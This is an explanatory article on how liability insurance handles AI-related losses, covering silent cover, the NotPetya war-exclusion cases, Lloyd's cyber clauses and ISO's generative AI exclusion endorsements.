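# Silent AI exposure, AI exclusions in insurance, and the limits of cover for frontier AI developers

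## How liability insurance works and what "silent" cover means

Silent AI exposure is the chance that an insurer will have to pay for an AI-related loss under a policy whose wording neither grants nor excludes cover for AI. Insurers wrote most of their standard business policies before companies handed customer service, hiring and programming to AI models. Since 2025 some insurers have added AI exclusions to those policies, and others have begun selling policies that explicitly cover AI risks. Over the same period the largest AI companies have struggled to buy as much insurance as they wanted, according to Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026).

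Insurers' decisions about covering AI interest people outside the trade because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. An insurer that excludes AI may have learned something about its dangers, or it may just be clarifying the wording of its contracts. Judging which is the case requires some knowledge of how those contracts work.

### Premiums, limits and towers

In exchange for a premium, liability insurance pays what the policyholder becomes legally liable to pay others. Suppose 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. An insurer covering all of them should expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, so it needs at least $10,000 from each company, plus something for expenses and the chance of a bad year. This calculation works only if the 1% estimate is roughly right and the companies' claims are largely independent of each other. Econofact notes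 that insurers lack reliable data to estimate the probability of AI claims.

A policy limit caps what the insurer pays. The most widely used US general liability policy, a standard form numbered CG 00 01, has several limits. *The CG 00 01 Form Decoded* (2020), a training presentation by the insurer Argo Group, gives sample limits of $1 million per occurrence (roughly, each accident) and $2 million in aggregate (for the whole year). If a company causes three unrelated accidents in a year, each costing $900,000, the insurer pays for the first two in full and contributes $200,000 to the third. A sublimit is a lower cap on one named kind of loss, such as the sample policy's $50,000 cap for fire damage to premises the company rents.

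How much an insurer pays can depend heavily on what counts as one occurrence. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Liability Insurance* (2018), a summary of US insurance law that courts can choose to follow, treats all harm from the same act or event as a single occurrence. Under that rule, a thousand people hurt by one faulty software update would probably share one $1 million limit.

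The policyholder usually bears the first part of a loss, called the retention. Until the policyholder has paid it, the insurer normally doesn't have to pay anything or provide a lawyer. (A deductible is similar, but the insurer handles the claim from the start and subtracts the amount at the end.) Retentions spare insurers from handling small claims and give policyholders a reason to be careful. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists such cost-sharing among insurers' tools against moral hazard, the drop in care that can follow once someone else bears the risk. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance.

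Large companies need more cover than one insurer will sell them, so they stack policies in a tower. Suppose a company has a primary policy of $5 million, a first excess policy of $10 million above it and a second excess policy of $10 million above that. An $18 million loss uses up the primary policy and the first excess policy and takes $3 million from the second. Under the default rules that the American Law Institute sets out, an excess insurer owes nothing until someone has paid the full amount of the layer below. If the first excess insurer goes bankrupt, the second does not cover the first's share, so the policyholder has to pay that $10 million itself.

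Excess policies often "follow form", which means they copy the terms of the primary policy. An AI exclusion in the primary policy can therefore apply to every layer above it. An excess insurer can also add its own exclusion, which leaves the company with $5 million of cover for an AI claim when it thought it had $25 million. PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026) reports that disputes over AI harms often end in disagreements about this follow-form language.

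Insurers can themselves buy insurance from reinsurers. An insurer cedes, or transfers, part of its risk to a reinsurer and pays it a share of the premium. The market's capacity for a given risk is the total amount that insurers and reinsurers are willing to stake on it.

### Who covers what

A business of any size tends to hold several policies, and insurers draft each one to exclude what the others cover. Five of these policies matter for AI.

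- General liability pays when the policyholder accidentally injures someone or damages tangible property. It also pays for a short list of other wrongs, including defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement in an advertisement. Purely financial losses mostly belong to other policies, as Colorado Lawyer's *Colorado CGL Coverage A Demystified* (2025) explains.
- Errors and omissions insurance (E&O) pays for a client's financial loss when the policyholder makes a mistake in a professional or technology service.
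- Cyber insurance responds mainly to data breaches, network outages and privacy claims.
- Crime insurance reimburses the policyholder's own money after theft or fraud. Depending on the wording, that can include a payment an employee makes to a fraudster posing as the boss.
- Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) pays for claims against the people who run a company, and often for shareholder suits against the company itself. Suits alleging that a firm misled investors about its AI are one example in Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders.

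These descriptions sort losses by the kind of harm and the kind of legal claim. Apart from the computers in the cyber policy, none of them mentions a technology. Fenwick's central point about AI coverage is that the nature of the claim, rather than the tool behind it, usually decides which policy applies.

### Silent, affirmative and excluded

A policy provides affirmative AI cover when it explicitly insures the risk. It excludes AI when its wording, or an endorsement (a page added to the policy), removes AI losses from cover. If the wording does neither, the cover is silent. The law firm blog post *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) uses this definition and finds silent AI across professional, public liability, cyber, and directors and officers (D&O) policies.

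The term comes from "silent cyber", the earlier discovery that ordinary property and liability policies might have to pay for cyberattacks. Silent AI exposure is harder to classify. Leung, Zhang and colleagues argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) that the question with silent cyber was usually whether a cyber event was part of some other loss, but that AI also raises the question of whether the model caused the loss, served as someone's tool, was itself the defective product, or just happened to be in use at the time.

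A policy that doesn't mention AI often covers AI losses. If an AI-controlled machine in a warehouse crushes a visitor's foot, the company has a general liability claim for bodily injury, much as it would if an employee had dropped a crate, unless another exclusion applies. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), written for policyholders, finds that AI losses still fall within traditional coverage under many existing insurance programs. Econofact reaches the same conclusion about cyber and general liability policies.

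The silent share of the market is hard to measure. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, and Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving to affirmative wording while American insurers focus on exclusions. Leung and colleagues checked 55 AI threats, from invented facts to cloned voices, against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where they could find any public position, 53% of the pairings were affirmative, 28% silent and 20% excluded. These figures overstate how much cover is available, because over half of the 26 items were AI products and the team accepted marketing material as evidence of cover, which they acknowledge makes the affirmative share an upper bound.

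In February 2025, the Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' research body, surveyed 600 businesses in six countries. All the businesses used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Among those with more than 50 employees, over 60% believed that their existing insurance covered the risks of generative AI. Many may be right, but the survey did not check their policies.

New exclusions also leave silent cover in some older policies. The standard general liability policy covers injury that happens during the policy year, even if the victim sues years later. If an AI system injures someone in 2024 and the victim sues in 2028, the claim falls under the 2024 policy, and an exclusion added in 2026 does not apply. E&O, cyber and D&O policies are usually "claims-made", which means they cover only claims made during the policy term, so an exclusion added at renewal applies to any claim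 made after that.

### Why unclear wording costs the insurer

When an insurance term has two reasonable meanings, US courts generally choose the one that favours the policyholder. This rule is called *contra proferentem*, "against the one who puts it forward", because the insurer almost always wrote the words. In the American Law Institute's version, a term is ambiguous if its language can reasonably bear more than one meaning when applied to the facts of the claim. The court then interprets the term against the party that supplied it, unless that party shows that a reasonable person in the policyholder's position would not read it that way. Courts also read grants of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly. The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, as the Arkansas Supreme Court held in *State Farm Mutual Auto Ins. Co. v. Baker* (1965).

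A policy is not ambiguous just because it omits AI. If the grant plainly covers the injured visitor's claim in the warehouse example, the tie-breaking rule isn't needed. The rule matters when it is unclear how old wording applies to new facts. Leung and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker takes control of an AI model by hiding instructions in material it reads. A cyber policy may require "unauthorized access" to a computer system, but the attacker never broke in. Prompt injection could reasonably be read as falling inside or outside that phrase, so the rule works against the insurer.

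An insurer can face costs well before any judgment, because many liability policies oblige it to defend the policyholder if any allegation in the suit, however weak, would be covered if proved. Under the standard general liability form, the insurer pays for this defence on top of the policy limit. An insurer that never priced AI risk may therefore have to pay for the defence first and ask a court to release it later, even if it has a good argument that its policy doesn't cover AI losses.

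The ambiguity rule, which reads an unclear term against whoever supplied it, does not guarantee that policyholders win. *A Theory of Insurance Policy Interpretation*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, calls the rule the first principle of insurance law but notes that insurers very often win even when the policyholder alleges ambiguity. The rule may also help the biggest buyers less. *RLLI Section 4*, a set of teaching notes from Open Casebook, raises the question of an exception for sophisticated policyholders, and a large company whose own broker drafted a clause could have that clause read against it.

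The obvious remedy for the insurer is to rewrite the policy so that it either clearly excludes AI losses or clearly covers them for a set premium. Either change removes the argument over whether the policy covers them. An insurer might reasonably make either one without a view on whether AI is especially dangerous.

### A chatbot's bad advice

A hypothetical company sells water heaters online. Its customer chatbot, built on another firm's AI model, tells 300 buyers that the heater they are looking at qualifies for a government rebate that does not exist. Each buyer loses $4,000, and together they sue for $1.2 million.

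The company turns first to its general liability policy. That policy almost certainly does not apply, because nobody is hurt, the heaters work, and the buyers have lost only money.

Its cyber policy probably won't cover the claim, even though a computer system gave the advice. The chatbot gave the wrong answer while working normally, and no one broke in, no data leaked and the network stayed up. Regulation Tomorrow warns that cyber policies are built around breaches and outages and are not general cover for AI errors.

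The D&O policy doesn't cover the claim either, because the buyers are suing the company over a sale and have no complaint against its directors. If the share price fell and investors sued the board for overstating how well the chatbot worked, D&O insurance might cover that suit.

That leaves errors and omissions insurance, the type best suited to bad advice that costs a customer money. A retailer may never have bought it. If it did, the policy probably covers mistakes in "professional services", and the insurer can argue that the retailer's chatbot does not provide any. The retailer will answer that advising customers on rebates is such a service, and that ambiguous wording should be read against the insurer. PropertyCasualty360 reports disputes on this point.

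If the company wins, and its policy has a $100,000 retention and a $1 million limit above it, the insurer pays $1 million of the $1.2 million loss and the company bears $200,000. With a $250,000 sublimit for AI, the company would bear $950,000.

If the chatbot instead tells a customer to block a safety valve, and the heater bursts and scalds the customer, the general liability policy, which was useless in the previous example, becomes the main source of payment unless it has one of the new AI exclusions. Fenwick uses the term "gap risk" for what happens as insurers narrow each policy separately, leaving each one covering only part of the problem.

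### Three meanings of "uninsurable"

People who call AI risk uninsurable can mean different things, and an exclusion is poor evidence for any of them. Leung and colleagues treat exclusions as a choice by particular insurers, since many of the risks that one policy excludes are covered by another.

Strictly, a risk is uninsurable when nobody will sell cover for it at any price. Deliberate wrongdoing has long been uninsurable in this sense. A company that knowingly lies to investors should not expect an insurer to pay for the consequences, whether the lie is about its AI or its oil reserves.

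More often, insurers will sell some cover, but the limits on offer add up to far less than the buyer could owe. A company with $100 million of insurance and a $1 billion judgment against it would have to find at least $900 million itself. Econofact describes the largest AI companies as being in this position, and the Geneva Association likewise expects insurers to hesitate to offer high limits while potential liabilities remain so uncertain. Such a shortage can ease, as it did in cyber insurance, where cover became more available as incidents accumulated and insurers had a little more data.

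The third meaning concerns losses too large for private insurers and reinsurers to bear even together. If the 1,000 companies in the earlier example, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, all rely on the same AI model and it fails them all at once, the insurer faces $1 billion in claims, having collected little more than $10 million in premiums that year. Signing up more customers who use the same model only increases the potential loss. Leung and colleagues consider this the one new insurability problem among the hardest cases they examined, and found no public product that covers such losses across many insurers. Such a product could be missing because the losses are too big for private capital, or because insurers have not yet worked out how to price them.

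## Silent cyber: NotPetya and the rewriting of policies

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world and gave insurers an early example of one failure hitting many policyholders at once. Some of the largest victims claimed under property policies, and their insurers refused to pay. The lawsuits and rule changes that followed over the next few years are the main precedent for what insurers are now doing with AI.

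Insurers already knew about the problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, had asked the industry about cyber risk in late 2015 and early 2016. In *Cyber underwriting risk*, a letter to insurers' chief executives, Moulder (2016) reported that nearly everyone accepted that silent cyber could cause large losses, but most firms had no robust way of measuring them. Aviation underwriters, who used no cyber exclusions, argued that their risk was zero or minimal, which Moulder found concerning. Moulder also expected the exposure to grow, because the more publicity cyberattacks received, the harder it would be for an insurer to argue that it had never meant to cover them.

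### The attack

Hackers spread NotPetya through M.E.Doc, a program that businesses in Ukraine use to send tax data to the government, according to the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). They broke into the Ukrainian company that made the program and hid backdoors in its updates. The drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine that checked for updates automatically, so it installed the malicious versions, as other users did.

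NotPetya encrypted data, left computers unusable and displayed a ransom demand. It reached about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually infected more than 40,000. Merck reported massive disruption to its manufacturing, research and sales. The malware spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil producer Rosneft.

### Merck's claim

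Merck had 26 property policies in three layers, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. These were "all risks" policies, which cover any physical loss or damage they do not exclude. They defined physical damage to include data corruption, and they also covered income lost if a malicious act disabled Merck's computers. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) puts the size of the dispute at $1.4 billion.

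The insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. Merck and its captive, an insurance company it owns, sued in August 2018. Many of the insurers settled before the appeals court heard the case, leaving eight that disputed $699 million, or just under 40% of Merck's total cover.

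These eight insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit and relied on "hostile", arguing that it covers any government action that shows ill will or a desire to harm. The trial court rejected this argument in December 2021, as did the appeals court in May 2023. The appeals judges read the exclusion as requiring military action and, because courts read exclusions narrowly, saw no reason to give "hostile" its broadest dictionary meaning. They held that the clause did not apply to an attack on a company that sold accounting software to ordinary businesses, whoever had launched it, so they did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible.

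Older cases supported them. Courts had applied war exclusions to Vietnam veterans' claims over the herbicide Agent Orange, and to a fire at a milk plant near Saigon caused by a drifting military flare. But they had refused to apply one to the destruction of a hijacked Pan Am airliner.

The trial judge also made a point that matters more for AI. Both sides knew that cyberattacks, including those by governments, were becoming more common, yet the insurers had kept virtually the same exclusion for many years. Because they could have rewritten it and did not, the judge concluded that Merck had every right to assume the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare.

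*What is Hostile or Warlike?*, the law firm Kennedys' commentary on the trial ruling, calls the decision wrong, partly because the judge read an undefined idea of "traditional" war into the exclusion and relied on cases from before the internet. The objection to "traditional" has some merit, since the word does not appear in the clause. It is weaker against the appeals court's decision, which relied on the ordinary meaning of "hostile or warlike action" and declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. The exclusion could still apply to a cyberattack in direct support of an invasion.

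The Supreme Court of New Jersey agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, but the parties settled in January 2024, just before oral argument. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The court then dismissed the appeals in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2024), which left the 2023 decision standing.

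### Mondelez's claim

The food company Mondelez lost about 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya (SecurityWeek, *Zurich rejects Mondelez $100 million NotPetya insurance claim*). Its property policy with Zurich expressly covered damage from malicious code. Zurich reportedly began processing the claim as usual, then refused to pay, citing the policy's exclusion for hostile or warlike action. Mondelez sued in October 2018. *'Act Of War' Questions In Cyberattack Insurance Case* (Garrie and Rosen, 2019) described the suit as the first to test whether a war exclusion applies to a cyberattack.

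Zurich's wording was broader than that in Merck's policies. Masters (2022) reproduces the clause, which excluded losses caused "directly or indirectly" by hostile or warlike action, whatever else contributed. This breadth might have helped Zurich if Mondelez had argued that the chain of events from Ukraine to its laptops was too long. But it left open what "hostile or warlike" meant, and the Illinois court never ruled on that question. According to Wood (2022), in *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*, the companies settled on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to close. An executive at the insurance broker Aon was not much surprised, and told The Record that Zurich had been "in a bit of hot water" (*Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*).

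### Were these policies silent?

Strictly, no, because both explicitly covered damage to data. The old war exclusion was the part that failed to mention cyber.

The industry uses "silent cyber" more loosely, to mean any cyber loss claimed under a policy other than a cyber policy. PCS Global Cyber, which estimates insured losses, put NotPetya's at more than $3 billion and attributed 90% of that to silent cyber, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Zurich Mondelez case to test cyber insurance*. The other 10%, a little over $300 million, is far less than Merck's claim alone, so PCS must have counted most of Merck's loss as silent if it counted that loss at all.

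The Merck decision is good evidence that insurers will struggle to extend an old exclusion to a new kind of event, such as a loss caused by AI. It is much weaker evidence about whether a court would find cover in a policy whose grant of cover was itself unclear.

### Making every policy choose

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017) suggested that insurers deal with silent cyber by charging for the risk and covering it explicitly, excluding it with robust wording, or putting a specific limit on it. An insurer could include cyber cover for free, provided its board had confirmed a thorough assessment of the possible losses. The Prudential Regulation Authority dates the statement to 5 July 2017, eight days after NotPetya, but it had published its proposals the previous November, so the attack did not prompt them.

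Progress was slow. The PRA surveyed insurers in May 2018, and Sweeney (2019) reported the results in *Cyber underwriting risk*. In property, marine, aviation and transport insurance, firms' estimates of their silent exposure ranged from zero to the full limits of their policies. Differences between their customers explained some of this range, but Sweeney thought much of it reflected different perceptions of the risk. Some firms compared the possible losses with those from a major US natural catastrophe. Sweeney asked insurers for an action plan by mid-2019.

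Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where separate groups of underwriters sell insurance under common rules, went further that July. Dunn (2019), in *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*, told underwriters that every policy must either exclude cyber losses or state that it covers them. The rule applied to property policies from 1 January 2020, with liability insurance and reinsurance to follow in 2020 and 2021. Where local law prevented a change of wording, underwriters had to treat the policy as covering cyber losses when adding up their exposure.

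The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the underwriters, drafted model clauses to help them comply. Its *Property and Marine Cyber Clauses* says that these are only illustrations and that members may agree other terms. *London Market Cyber Exclusions*, a guide by the broker BMS, says customers expected insurers to add exclusions, replace older ones, or offer explicit cover, possibly at extra cost.

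Model cyber clauses differ a good deal between types of insurance. In Lloyd's Market Association's *Published LMA Model Cyber Clauses* (2026), the clauses for ordinary commercial property all exclude cyber, though some restore limited cover. For the main class of directors' and officers' insurance, the listed clauses all affirm cover, some with limited exceptions. Moulder wrote in 2016 that such policies could not reasonably exclude cyber, because they exist to cover the broad range of risks that directors face. The list does not show how often underwriters use each clause, but it suggests that they were sorting cyber losses between policies rather than declaring them uninsurable.

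### Attacks by states

When property insurance excludes cyber losses, standalone cyber policies become more important, and another attack like NotPetya could hit the insurers who sell them. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* (November 2021) set out four model exclusions for these policies.

The strictest clause, Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2021), excludes all losses resulting directly or indirectly from war or a "cyber operation". The main evidence of who was responsible is whether the government of the country where the affected computer is located has blamed a state. This gives the parties a starting point for the question they disputed in Merck. The most generous clause, Lloyd's Market Association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2021), defines an "impacted state"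 as one whose essential services, security or defence suffered major harm.

Few insurers adopted the clauses voluntarily. Industry executives were still debating the wording six months later, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration* (2022), and the broker Howden's *State-sponsored Cyber Attacks* attributes the slow uptake to resistance from brokers and policyholders. Lloyd's then ruled that, from 31 March 2023, every standalone cyber policy in its market had to exclude losses from state-backed attacks unless it agreed otherwise, according to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023). The law firm noted that this could put Lloyd's policies at odds with those of other insurers, although the large reinsurer Munich Re supported the change.

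Despite that description, many of the permitted clauses leave some state-backed attacks covered. Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, sorts them into seven types, of which the first four show the range. Suppose that a state-backed attack cripples essential services in Ukraine, and that the same malware wipes a company's computers in New Jersey. Whether the exclusion removes the company's loss depends on the clause:

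| Clause | Attack outside a war | Attack as part of a war | Lloyd's rule for policies from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Type 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Type 3 | Not excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Type 4 | Not excluded | Not excluded | Barred |

Unlike Type 2, Type 1 excludes attacks that occur outside a war and do no serious damage to any state. Although Lloyd's barred the cover in Type 4, underwriters may still insure cyberattacks that form part of a conventional war if they do so explicitly, for example in a separate product.

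Turk's justification was that states may attack to disrupt other states, so their attacks may be designed to cause widespread failures. Such failures produce correlated losses. Turk acknowledged that some state-backed attacks pose no such danger and that widespread failures can have other causes. The attacker's identity is therefore a rough proxy for Lloyd's concern, the number of policyholders who would claim at once.

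### What happened to cyber insurance

In 2018, insurers were broadening their standalone cyber policies. Sweeney found them adding cover for lost income and reputational damage, sometimes with high limits relative to premiums. By the time of the 2021 war clauses, the market had tightened sharply. Atlas Magazine reports that Lloyd's underwriters cut their cyber cover by about half and charged higher rates. Ransomware claims had surged in the same period, so the shortage of cover should not be blamed on the rewriting of other policies.

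The shortage did not last. In 2024 Turk called cyber a rapidly growing class. *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors* (Wells, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Lloyd's rated the adequacy of cyber prices as "marginal" and weakening rapidly, because rates were falling. Insurance News reports the same warning for property and energy. A few years after excluding cyber from many ordinary policies and adding war exclusions to specialist cyber policies, insurers were still competing hard enough to worry Lloyd's about their margins.

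### Does the comparison with AI hold?

The reinsurer Swiss Re compared AI with silent cyber in its 2024 SONAR report on emerging risks. Leung and colleagues likewise find that the growth of AI policies alongside AI exclusions closely resembles what happened with cyber.

The comparison with silent cyber explains well why insurers act. The judge in Merck's trial held it against the insurers that they had known about cyberattacks but had not changed their policy wording. An insurer that knows its customers use AI and renews their policies unchanged could face a similar argument, so it may want an exclusion before it has received any AI claims.

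The comparison is weaker on causation. Everyone in the NotPetya cases agreed that malware had disabled the computers, and they argued about what kind of act had sent it. With AI, as Leung and colleagues point out, it may be unclear what part the technology played in the loss at all. An architecture firm could meet the problem in four ways:

- An AI model miscalculates a load and a balcony collapses. The AI is arguably the cause.
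- A fraudster clones a partner's voice and persuades the bookkeeper to send money. The AI is a tool.
- The firm sells its design model to other architects, and the model gives them faulty plans. The AI is the product.
- An architect gives a client bad advice in a report, having used AI only to correct the grammar. The AI is part of the background.

An exclusion for any loss "arising out of" AI threatens the firm's cover in the first three cases. It should not apply in the fourth, but a firm whose staff use AI in most of their work may often have to argue that it doesn't. A similarly broad cyber exclusion in a property policy would usually not affect cover for storms and ordinary fires.

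Still, the boundaries of cyber risk were never clear. The PRA's definition, which Lloyd's adopted, included accidental acts and lost data as well as attacks. If a software error in a factory controller starts a fire, the insurer has to decide whether the loss is a cyber loss or a fire loss, much as it would have to decide whether the balcony collapse is an AI loss or a design error. Property underwriters dealt with such cases by excluding cyber and then restoring cover for particular kinds of damage. Insurers could do the same for AI, but across many more types of policy, and companies that lost cover would have less to replace it with. Specialist cyber policies were already on sale when Lloyd's made property underwriters choose whether to cover or exclude cyber, whereas Leung and colleagues describe the market for AI policies as small.

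### Who has required clarity on AI

Neither the PRA's 2017 statement nor Lloyd's 2019 bulletin mentions AI. Both define cyber risk broadly enough to include some AI failures, such as a model that accidentally deletes a customer's data. A chatbot's bad advice or a biased hiring decision fits these definitions less easily, because the computer system is working normally.

In Lloyd's May 2026 market message, Wells reports, Turk warned that AI was raising new questions about coverage. Insurance Times reports that Lloyd's and the Lloyd's Market Association are working on clearer wordings for cyber products, but the 2019 rule was meant to apply to every policy in the market.

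Some of the best-known US insurance guidance on AI concerns how insurers themselves use it, for instance to set prices or decide whom to insure. This guidance includes the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model bulletin and New York's Circular Letter No. 7, which Leung and colleagues list among regulators' publications on AI. Neither document requires an insurer to tell a business whether its liability policy covers the AI that the business uses.

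## The standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies

In the United States, much of the new AI wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), ISO writes the standard forms that most general liability insurers build on. The CG 00 01 policy described earlier is one of these forms. ISO belongs to Verisk, a company that sells data and policy wording to insurers. When ISO publishes a new exclusion, insurers across the country can add it to their policies without drafting their own.

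Since 1 January 2026 ISO has offered three optional endorsements that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer can attach one to every policy, only to those that concern it, or to none. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, says Verisk developed them after insurers asked for a way to handle the risk. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, argues in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that without exclusions underwriters might refuse to cover some customers at all. Lam has an interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. An insurer that is willing to cover a builder's falls and fires but unsure about the builder's AI software can exclude the AI risk and still cover the rest.

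### What each form removes

The forms refer to two parts of the standard policy: Coverage A, for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B, for "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording of all three endorsements:

| Form | Policy it amends | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Coverage A and Coverage B |
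| CG 40 48 | General liability | Coverage B only |
| CG 35 08 | Products/completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 35 08, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), amends a separate policy part that covers only harm from products already sold and work already finished. A builder with an ordinary general liability policy usually has cover for finished work inside that policy, so CG 40 47, rather than CG 35 08, would remove that cover for generative AI.

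The earlier example of the water heater retailer shows how the other two forms differ. If the retailer's chatbot tells a customer to block a safety valve and the heater bursts, CG 40 47 removes cover for the scalded customer's claim, but CG 40 48 does not. If the chatbot falsely tells customers that a rival's heaters explode, both forms remove cover for the rival's defamation claim.

PropertyCasualty360 describes the forms in two ways that are hard to reconcile. It says ISO never considered generative AI exposure when writing its general liability policies, so the endorsements merely clarify the original intent. But it also expects that attaching an endorsement will generally reduce cover, because the policies did not previously exclude the risk. The second description fits the burst heater better, since the endorsement takes away cover that the retailer would otherwise have.

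### What counts as generative AI

The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data and able "to create content or responses". The definition gives text, images, audio, video and code as examples but is not limited to them. The Big “I” reports that Verisk drew on definitions from government sources and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners.

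This definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it was used. A large language model that a company uses only to sort invoices still counts as generative AI, because it could also write a letter.

"Responses" is the vaguest word. A camera system that checks machine parts for cracks does not write or draw anything, but an insurer might call its "pass" or "fail" result a response. The policyholder has the stronger argument, because the examples are all things that people would ordinarily call content, and a definition that covered every trained system would make the word "generative" redundant.

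 The Big “I” draws a similar line between AI that processes data to reach decisions and AI that creates something new.

If courts accept that line, the ISO forms leave much AI risk covered. To show why AI worries insurers, Lyons describes a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims. That system probably falls outside ISO's definition, so the manufacturer would keep its cover for those claims even with CG 40 47 attached. The same reasoning applies to a warehouse robot with a model trained only to steer.

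The ISO forms are broader in another respect, because they do not mention who used the AI. Some insurers' own exclusions apply only to use "by the insured", as in the wording quoted in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026). The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that relying on another company's AI tool may not avoid the ISO exclusion, and the insurance broker Gallagher, in *What construction companies should know*, reads it as potentially reaching AI used by vendors and consultants. A builder could therefore lose cover because its architect used an AI tool without telling the builder.

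### How close the connection must be

Everything else depends on three words, "arising out of". Insurers have used them for decades, and courts disagree about what they mean.

Most courts read "arising out of" broadly, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance reference material. Under the majority rule, an injury arises out of something if it grew or flowed from it, even if that thing was not the proximate cause (roughly, a cause direct enough for the law to assign responsibility to it). Florida's supreme court held in 2005 that the phrase, in a general liability exclusion, can mean as little as "having a connection with". New York courts require "some causal relationship", and have applied an exclusion where a man was hurt unloading a shipping trailer, even though the alleged cause was a defective lift.

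The closest match to ISO's wording comes from asbestos litigation. General Refractories, which made heat-resistant products, had two excess policies from the mid-1980s that excluded losses "arising out of asbestos". The trial court thought this could refer only to raw asbestos, not to products containing it. In 2017 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed, holding that in a Pennsylvania exclusion the phrase "unambiguously requires 'but for' causation", meaning that the exclusion applies if the loss would not have happened without asbestos. The court called this meaning well settled and wanted insurers and policyholders to be able to rely on it, according to Troutman Sanders' *Third Circuit Curbs Insurers’ Asbestos Exposure*.

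An insurer could make the same argument about AI almost word for word. A policyholder might answer that asbestos fibres injure people directly, whereas an AI model's text usually does harm only after somebody acts on it. That difference may not help the policyholder much under a "but for" test, which depends only on whether the harm would have happened anyway.

Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, warns that the exclusion could cover claims only tangentially related to generative AI, but the test does limit it. Suppose a builder uses a chatbot to polish the cover letter for a bid and wins the job, and a scaffold later collapses because a worker failed to secure it. If the builder would have won the job without the chatbot's edits, the accident would have happened without AI, and the exclusion should not apply.

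A minority of courts require a closer connection. Indiana courts look for the "efficient and predominating cause". The state's supreme court developed that test in a 1973 case about a delivery driver who fell through a homeowner's basement stairs. The truck's insurer did not have to pay, because the accident arose out of the bad stairs and not the use of the truck. An Indiana appeals court later applied the same test to an exclusion, where it helps the policyholder. The Supreme Court of South Carolina held in *McPherson v. Michigan Mut. Ins. Co* (1993) that "arising out of" in a general liability exclusion means "caused by". *Court split 'arising out of' insurance policy exclusions* (Nesbitt, 2016) reports that California courts disagree about exclusions.

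### A fallen walkway and a blog post

Gallagher gives the example of staff approving an AI-assisted shop drawing, the detailed plan a fabricator works from, with an error that contributes to a structural failure. Suppose the AI tool specifies bolts that are slightly too thin for a steel walkway, and an engineer approves the drawing. The installers then leave out a quarter of the bolts. The walkway would have survived either mistake alone, but together they cause it to collapse, and an injured visitor sues the contractor for $800,000.

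In the other case, the owner of a roofing company writes a blog post falsely claiming that a rival was fined for fraud. An AI tool shortens the post and adds a punchier headline. The owner publishes it, and the rival sues for $300,000.

Both companies have general liability policies with CG 40 47 attached, and no other exclusion applies. The likely results under three readings are:

| Reading of "arising out of" | Walkway | Blog post |
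|---|---|---|
| Some connection with the AI | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| Would not have happened but for the AI | Excluded | Probably covered |
| The AI was the main cause | Probably covered | Covered |

Under the "but for" test, the contractor has no cover for the walkway, because full-size bolts would have held even with some missing. It must pay the whole $800,000 itself. Under Indiana's test, it can argue that the engineer and the installers were the main cause, and the insurer pays if that argument succeeds.

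The blog post leads to a different result under the "but for" test because the owner's draft already contained the false accusation. The rival would probably have suffered much the same harm without the AI edits. A court that requires only a connection could still find the claim excluded, since the published text came partly from an AI model. If the model had invented the fine, the insurer would have a strong case under all three readings.

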